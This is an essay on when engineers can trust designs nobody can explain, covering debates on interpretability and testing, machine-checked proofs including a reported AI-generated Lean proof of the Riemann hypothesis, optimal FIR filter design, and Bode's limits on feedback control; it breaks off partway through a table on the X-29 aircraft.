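# Impossibility theorems and trust in uninterpretable designs, from digital filters to learned AI

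## What it means to trust a design that nobody can explain

An uninterpretable design is one that works even though nobody can say what each of its parts contributes. Engineers have relied on such designs for decades. A digital filter that takes the hum out of a recording multiplies successive sound samples by a list of fixed numbers and adds up the products, and no number on the list has a separate function. The same is true of the parts of many error-correcting codes, automatic controllers and computer-designed antennas, and of trained neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. Engineers lack, to varying degrees, a mechanistic understanding of these designs, that is, an account of how their internal parts produce their behaviour.

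In the older fields, engineers rely partly on mathematics to decide when it is reasonable to trust a design whose workings nobody can explain. They write a specification, which states precisely what the design must do and within what tolerances. They adopt an environment model, a mathematical description of the world in which they assume the design will operate. They also have theorems about what any design could achieve under that model. For learned AI, the specification is often vague and the environment model missing, so it is unclear how much of the older practice carries over.

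### Search, design and explanation

In *Search versus design*, Alex Flint (2020) argued that trusting anything sophisticated requires an explanation of it. His argument starts by distinguishing two ways of making things, search and design. In search, an engineer defines a score, and an automatic process tries many candidates and keeps whichever scores best. Training a neural network is search in this sense, since each step adjusts the parameters to improve the score. In design, people build from materials they already understand. They alternate between construction, which joins parts together, and factorization, which rearranges the result into pieces that can each be described briefly.

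Design therefore produces an artefact and what Flint calls a helpful story about it. The story has to be simple enough to hold in mind and accurate enough that acting on it causes no surprise or harm. A programmer who adds a "row" to a database "table" relies on such a story and can ignore which bits change in memory. Search has no factorization step. It scores artefacts only on performance, and most artefacts that perform well are tangled.

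Flint's main example is an engineer who trains a neural network to sort lists of integers. Conditions are nearly ideal, because the engineer knows exactly what a sorted list is, can generate unlimited training examples, and knows the full range of possible inputs. Even if the network passed every test, Flint would not use it where a single wrong output would kill many people, because any set of tests has a longest list and a largest integer, and infinitely many cases lie beyond them. He would instead take the network apart layer by layer, write down in rough code what each piece does, and check whether the whole amounts to a correct sorting method. He concludes that black-box testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs, suits simple artefacts, but that trusting complex ones requires decomposing them.

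The example shows that finitely many tests leave infinitely many inputs uncovered, but it does not show that only decomposition can cover them. Even in Flint's own procedure, decomposition prepares for a final verification step. One commenter on the post also objected to the stakes, arguing that if a single sorting error can kill, the fault lies with whoever built a system that cannot tolerate one. Flint conceded the example but maintained that advanced AI systems will need some properties that hold at every moment, and that nobody can establish those by testing from outside.

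Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by keeping opaque models out of high-stakes decisions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) called it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes in more than 130 factors, but a list of three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicts equally well. In a project on failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms her team compared differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped far more, because it let the team find and correct errors in the data.

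Flint summarises the general argument behind these cases in his discussion of her work. A finite dataset is not enough to identify one best model. Many models will score very close to the optimum, and with so many, there is a good chance of finding one that people can understand.

Rudin also rejects the common compromise of keeping the opaque model and fitting a simpler model to it as an "explanation". If the simpler model always matched the original, nobody would need the original. A simpler model that matches 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user does not know which cases those are.

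Rudin's evidence is good for the kind of problem she works on, where the data come as tables of meaningful quantities such as age or number of arrests. For images she makes a weaker claim, that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. She allowed that some high-stakes task might require a complete black box, though she had not come across such a task. Nobody has a three-rule list that can translate between languages or write software, so her advice doesn't settle whether to trust a black box for tasks like these.

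### Proof in place of explanation

Another commenter on Flint's post suggested relying on formal proofs instead of explanations. Suppose one method produces a sorting program with full documentation, and another produces code with a formal proof that it sorts. Anyone can rely on the code with the proof without understanding it. The commenter added that this approach works whenever someone can formally define success. For sorting, the definition takes one line: the output must be in ascending order and contain exactly the integers of the input. The second condition is needed because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the first. The commenter's example of a harder task was turning a photograph of a horse into a convincing photograph of a zebra, for which nobody has a formal definition of success.

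The proof in this example is a certificate, which is machine-checkable evidence that proves a property of one particular design. Engineers also use three other kinds of theory, and sorting can illustrate them all.

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no design of a given class can do better than a stated limit. For example, every program that correctly sorts five items by comparing two at a time needs at least seven comparisons in the worst case. The items can arrive in 120 different orders, and because each comparison has two possible outcomes, six comparisons can tell apart at most 2⁶ = 64 orders. Some impossibility theorems are trade-off laws, under which improving a design on one requirement makes it worse on another.

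An achievability theorem is a proof that some design reaches, or comes close to, a stated performance. A known method sorts any five items in seven comparisons, which matches the limit from the counting argument, so that limit is exact. For twelve items the same argument gives a limit of 29, but exhaustive computer search has shown that every method needs at least 30. A design's gap to the limit is the difference between what it achieves and what an impossibility theorem allows, so even the best design for sorting twelve items has a gap of one comparison.

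A synthesis procedure is an algorithm that takes a specification and returns a design meeting it, or reports that it found none. A language model coupled to a proof checker fits this definition, because the checker rejects any output that fails. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested off-the-shelf models on 12,504 formal specifications, each calling for a program with a proof. The models succeeded on 82% of the specifications written in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The problems differed between languages, but *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same 77 classical algorithms in all three, and success still fell from 40.3% in Dafny to 7.8% in Lean. A missing proof may therefore reflect the proof language more than any fault in the program.

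Writing the specification is separately difficult. In *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of 1,006 programming-contest problems, the strongest of ten models wrote working code from a plain description 97.51% of the time. It wrote an adequate formal specification 57.16% of the time, and produced the specification, code and proof together for only 6.76% of the problems. Those figures date from May 2026, and AI systems have since produced far larger proofs.

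An impossibility theorem shows that no design can beat a limit, but not that a particular design comes near the limit or is safe. The seven-comparison limit on sorting five items holds for every correct program in its class, including bubble sort, a simple textbook method that needs ten comparisons. It would still hold if nobody had ever found anything better than bubble sort. The limit also concerns only comparisons, so a program could sort five items in seven comparisons and then erase the disk. To learn how a particular design behaves, an engineer needs a certificate for it, or measurements. What the impossibility theorem adds to those is not obvious in general, and it may differ from field to field.

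In November 2026, mathematicians faced a practical question about how much to trust a certificate by itself. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. He published no paper explaining it in ordinary language, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the result.

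The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for that confidence. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly the Mathlib statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. None of these checks required anyone to see why the hypothesis is true, so the case is a clear counterexample to the claim that trust needs decomposition.

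Some mathematicians still objected. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) protested that no human could claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could confirm it with full certainty. The complaint about certainty looks weak given the four checks. The complaint about understanding is fair, but it concerns what mathematics is for, and a certificate cannot provide understanding. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, had made a milder complaint a week earlier in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority".

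Trusting a machine-checked proof means trusting the checker and the formal statement, and either can be wrong. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, a flaw that could let a checker accept an invalid proof. Wrong statements are a more common problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, includes a plausible two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Longer statements are harder to inspect. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-written library, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the relevant ones.

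For a machine that acts in the world, the specification and the environment model together play the role of the formal statement. No proof checker can check whether the environment model matches the real environment. If the machine contains a neural network, even the mechanical work of proving that the network meets a given specification is often very hard.

### Judging a system by its behaviour

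If proofs are scarce, people can still watch what a system does. In *Trust in AI* (2022), Max Shen, then at the biotechnology company Genentech, argued that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient. He begins by asking what the user trusts the system to do, and calls the answer a trust contract. The contract consists of the kind of data the system will receive, one or more computable measures of its behaviour on that data, and a rule for what counts as success. Trustworthiness is then the probability that the system fulfils the contract, given the available evidence.

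Shen calls a piece of evidence paired with the conclusion it supports a "behaviour certificate". The term is looser than "certificate" in the sense above, since an ordinary test result qualifies. His central argument is that nobody has to look inside a model, because a contract concerns only what the model does, and someone who can run the model on any input can gather evidence about anything it does. He also points out that reading a large program is not enough for programmers to trust it, so they run it. His everyday examples are doctors, who rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients, who come to trust their pacemakers.

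The everyday cases are less helpful than they look, because a doctor who cannot explain the electrocardiogram machine trusts it partly because its manufacturer can. The central argument follows from the definitions, as Shen observes, and is only as good as they are. It assumes that users can say what they want in computable terms and can get the right data. When they cannot, they must infer how a design will behave in the field from how it behaves elsewhere, and Shen concedes that the effort can be enormous even with full freedom to run a model.

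Shen grants that looking inside a model can be valuable, mainly for finding faults. Analysts found that one image classifier recognised chocolate sauce by the spoon beside it, which is excellent evidence that it will fail on sauce without a spoon. Finding that a model relies on sensible features is much weaker evidence that it will succeed. Shen also disagrees with Rudin about which model to choose. If a black box fulfils the contract more reliably than a transparent model, he considers the black box more trustworthy.

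One of his examples fits neither testing nor decomposition. Some networks process a set of items with layers that have no information about the items' positions, and then average the results. Shuffling the input does not change the output. This follows from the architecture alone, so it holds for every input, tested or not, whatever the network has learned. The guarantee is narrow, but it shows that a person can prove something about all of a system's behaviour while understanding very little of its mechanism.

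In *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018), Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist then at Berkeley, reached a similar position from law and policy, calling talk of inscrutable systems a "category error". Someone built the system for a purpose and decided that it was good enough to use. Outsiders can ask for the reasons behind that decision, and they can measure the system's inputs, outputs and effects. In many cases, he thinks, they do not need to understand the precise mechanism. Safety-critical engineering already works roughly this way. Aircraft designers start with properties that must always hold, such as that a pilot's control moves the right surface on the wing, and derive requirements from them, such as several actuators in case one fails. If a company has simply applied machine learning to data without deciding what the result should capture, Kroll would call that malpractice rather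 than inscrutability.

Kroll and Flint disagree less than their titles suggest. Kroll accepts that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally hard to understand, but denies that this excuses anyone. His remedy, however, requires a purpose definite enough to check the system against. The maker of a credit-scoring model can state such a purpose, but the maker of a general-purpose language model cannot list all the ways people will use it, and so can validate much less.

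### How much testing can establish

Shen and Kroll both give trials great weight, but statistics limits what trials can establish. Suppose a system has completed n independent trials without failing, and let p be its probability of failing in one trial. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methodological guide, recommends it when a drug has caused no observed harm in a sample of more than 30 patients.

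So 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate below one in a thousand, which is enough for many purposes. Designers of life-critical systems want much lower rates. If each hour of operation counts as a trial, supporting a rate below one failure in a billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running side by side would need 34 years, and after a single failure the test would no longer support that rate.

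In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a system, such as flight software, with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester with one copy should expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With ten copies, which they thought was close to the most that budgets usually allow, the expected wait is still about 114,000 years.

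They then examined two ways around this calculation. One is to extrapolate from the debugging record. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to under 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

The other way is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions and the majority decides. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the majority will be wrong about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, and found that versions failed together far more often than it predicts. Testing for joint failures at the very low rates that matter would take as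 long as testing the whole system. In Butler and Finelli's example, three versions seem independent because a century of testing has produced no joint failure, but the true rate of joint failures is about a thousand times what independence implies.

The one exception is a system that rarely receives inputs but can be tested quickly. If it receives one input a month and a tester can run each test in a tenth of a second, it could meet the same one-in-a-billion target after an expected 16 days of testing. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, far too many for this exception to apply. Fast testing also generally uses simulated inputs, so the result is only as good as the simulator's model of the environment.

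The rule of three holds only if someone notices every failure and the trials resemble the conditions of use. Noticing every failure is simple for a sorting program but much harder for medical advice. If Flint's network sorted a million lists correctly, the rule would put its failure rate below three in a million for lists like those in the test, but the rate for longer lists would remain unknown. Butler and Finelli did not think better experiments would help at the lowest failure rates. They concluded that the choice between redundant versions and formal verification at those rates has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning that no experiment can confirm.

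## Digital filters whose coefficients have no separate meaning

Digital filters escape the limits on testing that Butler and Finelli described, because one short test can establish how a filter will treat every input. In a finite impulse response (FIR) filter, each output is a weighted sum of the most recent input samples. If x(n) is the input sample at time n, a filter with N coefficients produces the output

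y(n) = h(0)x(n) + h(1)x(n − 1) + … + h(N − 1)x(n − N + 1).

Engineers call N the filter's length and N − 1 its order.

A tester can feed such a filter a single 1 followed by zeros, and it will output each of its coefficients in turn, h(0), h(1), h(2) and so on. Any other input is a series of such pulses at different strengths and times, and the filter's output is the sum of its responses to them. The tester can therefore predict the output for any input from this one test, but only because they already know that the device computes a fixed weighted sum of N samples. Flint's sorting network allows no comparable test, because its output for one list does not determine its output for another.

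Engineers usually describe a filter by its frequency response. A steady tone leaves the filter at the same frequency, with only its strength and timing changed. The frequency response gives both changes at every frequency from 0 to 0.5 cycles per sample, the highest frequency that samples can represent. Since any input is a mixture of tones, the frequency response completely describes what the filter does. Parks and Burrus caution in *Digital Filter Design* that a filter that blocks a steady tone still lets something through when the tone starts and stops, because a short burst contains other frequencies too.

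Many designers make the coefficients symmetric, so that the list reads the same forwards and backwards. Such a filter delays all frequencies equally, so the designer only has to choose its gain, the factor by which it multiplies the strength of each tone.

### From specification to coefficients

A low-pass filter keeps low frequencies and removes high ones. Its specification consists of four numbers: the passband edge, the stopband edge, the passband ripple δ₁ and the stopband ripple δ₂. The gain must stay within δ₁ of 1 up to the passband edge, and within δ₂ of 0 from the stopband edge upwards. The specification does not limit the gain between the edges, in the transition band.

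Take edges of 0.20 and 0.25 cycles per sample, with ripples of 0.01 and 0.001. For audio sampled 48,000 times a second, this filter would keep everything below 9,600 hertz and reduce everything above 12,000 hertz at least a thousandfold. James Kaiser's formula, which Parks and Burrus quote, estimates the order it needs from the ripples and the width Δf of the transition band:

order ≈ (−20 log₁₀ √(δ₁δ₂) − 13) / (14.6 Δf) = (50 − 13) / (14.6 × 0.05) ≈ 50.7.

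Halving the transition band to 0.025 doubles the estimate to about 101. The formula is an empirical fit and proves nothing about any particular filter. Parks and Burrus recommend different formulas for very narrow or very wide passbands.

Suppose the designer tries order 52, which means 53 coefficients. Because of the symmetry only 27 of them are free, and the gain is a sum of 27 cosine terms:

A(f) = c₀ + c₁ cos(2πf) + c₂ cos(2π·2f) + … + c₂₆ cos(2π·26f).

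No choice of these numbers makes the gain exactly 0 across the whole stopband, except the one that makes the filter output nothing. The designer therefore looks for the choice that makes the largest error as small as possible. Because the tolerance is ten times tighter in the stopband than in the passband, the designer multiplies stopband errors by ten. A filter then meets the specification exactly when its weighted error stays within 0.01 throughout both bands. This weighting is current practice. *FIR filter design with Parks-McClellan Remez* (Estévez, 2026), a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, gives the same factor of ten as a rule of thumb for these ripples.

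Parks and McClellan (1972), in *Chebyshev Approximation for Nonrecursive Digital Filters with Linear Phase*, solved this problem with a procedure that lets the designer place the band edges exactly, which earlier algorithms did not allow. They recast the problem as one of polynomial approximation. If x = cos(2πf), then cos(2π·2f) = 2x² − 1, and each further cosine is also a polynomial in x, so the gain is a polynomial of degree 26. Evgeny Remez had published a method in 1934 for finding the best polynomial approximation to a function. For this filter, the method works as follows.

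1. Choose 28 trial frequencies inside the two bands, one more than the number of free coefficients.
2. Solve 28 linear equations for the 27 coefficients and one further unknown, δ, so that the weighted error at the trial frequencies is +δ, −δ, +δ and so on.
3. Compute the error across both bands and find its peaks.
4. If no peak is larger than δ in size, stop. Otherwise exchange the trial frequencies for 28 of the peaks, alternating in sign and including the largest, and return to step 2.

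Parks and Burrus illustrate the exchange with a problem small enough to solve by hand, finding the straight line that best approximates x² between 0 and 1. A line has two coefficients, so the method needs three trial points.

| Trial points | Equalised error δ | Largest error anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |
| 0, 0.625, 1 | 0.1172 | 0.1328 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

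After the third pass the two errors agree, and the best line is x − 1/8.

### A floor under the error

The table also shows how much the error could still fall at each pass. The best achievable error can be no higher than the largest error, since some line achieves that, and no lower than the equalised error, by a bound due to the Belgian mathematician Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin. So after the second pass, the best achievable error lies between 0.1172 and 0.1328.

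The proof for the filter is short. Suppose the current candidate has errors of alternating sign and size δ at 28 frequencies, and some rival filter of the same kind has a smaller error everywhere. At each of the 28 frequencies, the candidate's gain minus the rival's must have the same sign as the candidate's error, because the rival's error is too small to reverse it. The difference therefore changes sign 27 times and has at least 27 zeros. But it is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 26, which can have at most 26 zeros, so no such rival exists.

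At every pass, this gives an impossibility theorem for the particular specification. If δ exceeds 0.01 on the first pass, no symmetric filter of order 52 can meet the specification, so the designer can stop and try a longer one.

Rabiner (1973), in *Approximate Design Relationships for Low-Pass FIR Digital Filters*, used the optimal design program to search for the shortest adequate filter. The search estimates the length from fitted formulas, runs the program, and adds or removes two coefficients at a time until it finds the shortest length that works. In one example the estimate was 17 coefficients, and the best filter of that length had a stopband ripple of 0.000193 against a target of 0.0001. Because that filter was optimal, no other filter with 17 coefficients could do better. With 19, the ripple was 0.0001001, within the 1% margin Rabiner allowed.

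By the alternation theorem, a gain with 27 free coefficients is the best possible if and only if its weighted error reaches its maximum size at 28 or more frequencies, with alternating signs. Only one such filter exists. The list of frequencies is a certificate, since anyone can compute the errors there and confirm that none is larger elsewhere, without knowing how the designer found the coefficients.

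On a real computer the peaks are never exactly equal, but de la Vallée Poussin's bound still applies. If 28 alternating peaks are all at least 0.0098 and the largest error is 0.0100, the filter's error is within about 2% of the smallest possible error.

A filter doesn't have to be optimal to meet its specification. To rely on it, an engineer only has to compute its gain across the two bands and compare it with the tolerances. The coefficients limit how fast the gain can change, so checking a fine enough grid of frequencies also rules out violations between grid points. With the floor, the engineer also knows which specifications are impossible to meet and when further searching is pointless.

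The floor also applies only to filters of the stated kind. Parks and Burrus designed the best symmetric low-pass filter with 21 coefficients for one pair of band edges, and its error was 0.0989. The best one with 20 coefficients had a slightly lower error, 0.0981, because an even length gives a gain of a slightly different form. Dropping the symmetry can help much more. For a filter that removes a narrow band of frequencies, they found that 9 asymmetric coefficients reduced the unwanted band by a factor of about 180, compared with about 30 for 21 symmetric ones. However, the asymmetric filter's delay varies with frequency.

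### What happens when one requirement changes

An optimal filter is a holistic design, meaning that a change to one requirement changes nearly every part at once. A filter with five coefficients is small enough to show this exactly. With the band edges at 0.20 and 0.25 and equal weights in both bands, the alternation theorem gives the coefficients

0.035, 0.430, 0.430, 0.430, 0.035,

with a largest error of 0.36. If the designer moves only the passband edge, from 0.20 to 0.15, the best filter becomes

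0.066, 0.369, 0.369, 0.369, 0.066,

and the error falls to 0.24. Every coefficient has changed, because every equation in step 2 of the algorithm contains all of them. An engineer cannot adjust the passband edge by finding the coefficient that controls it, because no single coefficient does.

Longer filters behave the same way. Parks and Burrus print two filters of length 21 that keep a middle range of frequencies and remove those on either side. The band edges differ by 0.03 to 0.07 between the two designs. All 11 free coefficients also differ, and eight have opposite signs.

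The second of these filters also shows how an optimal design can go wrong. Its largest error in the specified bands is 0.110, hardly worse than the first filter's 0.107, and the alternation theorem confirms that the design is the best possible for its specification. But Parks and Burrus had widened one transition band from 0.04 to 0.17, and the gain has a large peak there. The printed coefficients give a gain of about 8.8 at 0.16 cycles per sample, so a tone at that frequency would come out almost nine times as strong. The certificate is correct, but it does not cover the transition band. Parks and Burrus advise designers always to inspect the response there, or to use a method that constrains every frequency.

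A specification that covers only frequency can also miss faults that appear in time. Another of their filters has a very narrow transition band and a large passband ripple, and its response to a single pulse includes small echoes before and after the main pulse. They point out that the unique best filter for those requirements must have echoes. The designer can remove the echoes only by relaxing a requirement, for example by widening the transition band.

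In both cases the fault is easy to find once someone looks for it, because the coefficients determine the whole response. An omission in a specification is much harder to find when nobody can compute how the design behaves outside the conditions the specification covers.

### Where the theory stops

The theorems concern exact real numbers, but a processor stores each coefficient with a limited number of digits. *The Parks McClellan algorithm* (Filip, 2015) treats rounding as a separate step that follows the optimisation and needs different mathematics. In a common 16-bit format, rounding changes each coefficient by at most 2⁻¹⁶, so it changes the gain of a 53-coefficient filter by at most 53 × 2⁻¹⁶, or about 0.0008. This worst-case change is most of the stopband tolerance of 0.001, though rounding errors usually cancel in part.

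The lower bound on error still applies after rounding, because a rounded filter is still a symmetric filter of the same length. However, the rounded filter is no longer guaranteed to reach that bound, since the coefficients of the unique best filter almost never fit the number format. The engineer can still recompute the response from the rounded coefficients and check it against the specification.

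Computing the optimal coefficients can fail. The exchange algorithm always converges in exact arithmetic, but in long filters the trial frequencies crowd together and small rounding errors can ruin the calculation. Filip tested three widely used packages, MATLAB, SciPy and GNU Radio. GNU Radio's program did not converge for a filter of order 200 with band edges of 0.20 and 0.25, and none of the three converged on two other specifications, of orders 200 and 1,040. Filip's own program solved all of these in under half a second, and with better starting points it also solved a problem of order 106,496.

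*Signal Processing Firmware for the Low Frequency Aperture Array* (2020) describes a radio telescope filter with 14,336 coefficients. The standard algorithm usually stops converging at a few hundred, so the engineers designed an optimal filter one sixteenth as long and interpolated between its coefficients to fill in the rest. Conventional methods would have needed at least 18,432 coefficients for the same performance. The alternation theorem does not guarantee that the interpolated filter is optimal, but the engineers could still compute its response.

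Convergence was still a practical concern in 2026. According to Estévez, SciPy used a C translation of the original Fortran code and had some convergence problems. The version in GNU Radio and Octave had many, and its source code contained comments from the 1990s about unfixed faults. His own program, pm-remez, uses Filip's numerical methods and can calculate with extra digits of precision when needed. For very long filters, he still recommends interpolating from a shorter one. Users do not have to trust any of these programs, because they can check the output against the specification and the alternation theorem.

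Arithmetic causes worse trouble in recursive filters, which compute each output partly from their own earlier outputs. The filter y(n) = 0.5y(n − 1) − 0.9y(n − 2) + x(n) is stable in exact arithmetic, and once the input stops, its output dies away by about 5% per sample. But a processor may store only numbers between −1 and 1 and wrap results outside that range, so that 1.167 becomes −0.833. If the input is zero and the last two outputs were −0.833 and then 0.833, the next should be 1.167, which wraps to −0.833. The one after that should be −1.167, which wraps to 0.833. The filter then oscillates forever at almost full strength. The proof of stability is valid, but it assumes exact arithmetic, which this processor does not perform.

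An FIR filter cannot sustain an oscillation like this, because it never uses its own output. An overflow spoils only one output sample. In *Finite-Duration Impulse-Response Digital Filters*, Rabiner listed guaranteed stability among the advantages of FIR filters and judged that the rounding problems of recursive filters are generally negligible in FIR filters. Some engineers therefore accept a longer filter whose behaviour is easier to guarantee.

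### Whether the filter is opaque

It is debatable whether an optimal FIR filter is uninterpretable. Each coefficient has a literal meaning, as the weight on a sample of a certain age. No coefficient has a separate role in meeting the specification, but engineers can explain part of the pattern. A perfect low-pass filter would need infinitely many coefficients, and a textbook formula gives their values. In the 21-coefficient low-pass filter of Parks and Burrus, the middle coefficient is 0.69994 where the formula gives 0.700, and its neighbours are 0.2569 where the formula gives 0.2575. The outermost coefficients, however, are 0.018 where the formula gives 0. The filter therefore has the general shape given by the formula, with adjustments made by the optimisation.

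Engineers can also describe a filter by its zeros, which are like the roots of a polynomial and have more meaning than the coefficients. Some zeros correspond to frequencies that the filter blocks completely. Parks, Rabiner and McClellan (1973), in *On the Transition Width of Finite Impulse-Response Digital Filters*, plotted the zeros of several optimal filters. In one with 11 coefficients, six of the ten zeros were of this kind, and together they blocked three frequencies. This resembles the factorization that Flint recommends, since each of these zeros has a short description. However, the zeros still move together when the specification changes, so the design remains holistic.

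Narwaria (2022) argued that anyone can read what a filter will do from its frequency response, so it is not a black box. He compared a filter that averages the current and previous samples with small neural networks that he trained to imitate it. The networks learned from 1,000 examples and did about equally well on 200 new ones, with a mean squared error of roughly 0.0001. Narwaria concluded that their weights had no meaningful connection to the filtering, and that this made the networks black boxes.

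That conclusion is too strong for one of the networks, which has only two hidden units. Multiplying out its printed weights shows that for two positive samples it computes 0.502 times one plus 0.498 times the other, which is almost exactly the average. For two negative samples, both hidden units switch off and the network outputs zero, whereas the filter would output their average. The reported error is so small that the test data can hardly have included such pairs. The single-pulse test would also have missed this fault, because a pulse of 1 makes both the filter and the network output about 0.5 twice in a row. Those outputs determine the response to every other input only if the device is known to compute a weighted sum, as the filter is.

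## Feedback controllers and the limits on what feedback can do

Unlike an FIR filter, a feedback controller can make a system unstable, because it responds to the effects of its own past actions. It measures what the system is doing, compares the measurement with a target and acts on the difference, which changes the next measurement. Engineers call the controlled system, such as an aircraft or a nuclear reactor, the plant. The plant and the controller form a loop.

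The basic measure of a loop is its sensitivity function, S. Write G for the plant's response to a tone of a given frequency and K for the controller's. If a disturbance d pushes the plant's output y, the controller acts against the output it measures, so y = d − GKy. Solving for y gives

y = S d, where S = 1/(1 + GK).

Feedback cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size at frequencies where S has size 0.1, and doubles them where S has size 2. S also shows how close the loop is to instability. If GK equaled −1 at some frequency, S would be infinite there and the loop would oscillate without any disturbance.

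Take a plant whose deviation from its target, left alone, grows by a factor of e every second. A controller pushes back four times as hard as the deviation grows. On paper this loop reduces disturbances at every frequency, and it cuts slow ones to a third. Now suppose that the motor doing the pushing takes about a tenth of a second to respond. The loop still cuts slow disturbances to a third, but it amplifies everything faster than about 3.2 radians per second, by up to 31%. (One cycle per second is 2π, or about 6.3, radians per second.)

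### A total that no controller can reduce

The amplification in this example follows from a law that the engineer Hendrik Bode published in 1945 for stable systems and that others later extended to unstable ones:

∫₀^∞ ln |S(jω)| dω = π (p₁ + p₂ + …).

Here S(jω) is the value of S at frequency ω. The numbers on the right are the real parts of the loop's unstable poles. Without control, an unstable pole at p makes a deviation grow like e^(pt), so the plant in the example has one unstable pole, at 1. If neither the plant nor the controller has an unstable pole, the right-hand side is zero.

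The law holds for any controller that stabilises the loop, provided that the loop is linear, does not change over time, and has one input and one output. The size of GK must also fall faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. Without the motor's delay, GK in the example falls only as fast as 1/ω, so the loop on paper could reduce every disturbance. Real hardware always responds with some delay, so a real loop cannot avoid the law this way.

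The proof integrates ln S around the edge of the right half of the complex plane. If the plant has no unstable poles, ln S has no singularities in that region and the integral is zero. Each unstable pole p makes S zero at p, so ln S is singular there and adds πp to the total.

Bode's integral implies that feedback that reduces disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. The reductions contribute negative amounts to the integral, and the amplification must offset them. With an unstable plant, the amplification has to outweigh the reduction by a fixed amount. In *Respect the Unstable*, Gunter Stein (2003) compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it.

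An obvious objection is that there are infinitely many high frequencies, so a designer could spread the amplification over them in a layer too thin to matter. Stein replied that even a thin layer requires the loop to follow a precise response over a very wide range. Physical hardware is predictable only up to some frequency Ω, which he called the available bandwidth. Beyond Ω, the designer can ensure little more than that the loop's response dies away, which leaves S close to 1. Nearly all the trading therefore takes place below Ω. The average of ln |S| over that range is πp/Ω, and since a peak cannot be lower than the average,

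peak of S ≥ e^(πp/Ω).

This limit explains why short sticks are harder to balance on a fingertip than long ones. An upright stick of length L, with its mass at the top, has an unstable pole at √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity. Stein put a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 radians per second. At 12.5 radians per second, the peak of the sensitivity function S must be at least 2.0 for a four-foot stick, 3.2 for an 18-inch stick, and 7.5 for a six-inch stick. Practice can lower these minimums only if it widens the person's bandwidth.

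### The X-29 calculation

Stein's main case was the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. A stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down, which wastes lift, so the X-29's designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds. The point where lift acts shifts with speed, which made the X-29 much more unstable at subsonic speeds, with a pole as high as 6 radians per second. At that rate, a deviation doubles every 0.12 seconds.

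Stein estimated the frequency up to which each part of the control system was reliable. The sensors were reliable up to about 120 radians per second, the aerodynamics up to 100 and the actuators that move the control surfaces up to 70. The bending of the fuselage and the sampling rate of the computers limited the whole loop to about 40. The peak of S therefore can't be lower than e^(6π/40), or 1.60.

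That figure accounts only for keeping the aircraft stable. Stein also required good performance up to 3 radians per second, which adds 3 to the exponent's numerator and raises the lower bound to e^((6π+3)/40), or 1.73. He gave it as about 1.75.

The X-29 had trouble meeting the requirement for phase margin, the extra lag that a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Military rules required 45 degrees. If S never exceeds M, the phase margin is at least 2 arcsin(1/(2M)). This bound is 36 degrees for a peak of 1.60 and 34 degrees for 1.73. The best phase margin Stein obtained with a realisable loop of the ideal shape was 35 degrees.

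Stein's analysis does not rule out a linear controller that gives the X-29 a phase margin above 36 degrees. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, rechecked the analysis for NASA and stressed that the formula gives a guaranteed minimum and the actual margin can be much larger. His detailed models of the X-29 under its normal digital controller show how much larger. In the table, the lower bound on the peak is e^(πp/40).

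| Flight condition | Unstable pole (rad/s) | Floor on peak of S | Actual peak | Guaranteed phase margin | Actual phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.26, 4,000 ft | 1.51 | 1.13 | 1.3 | 45° | 49° |
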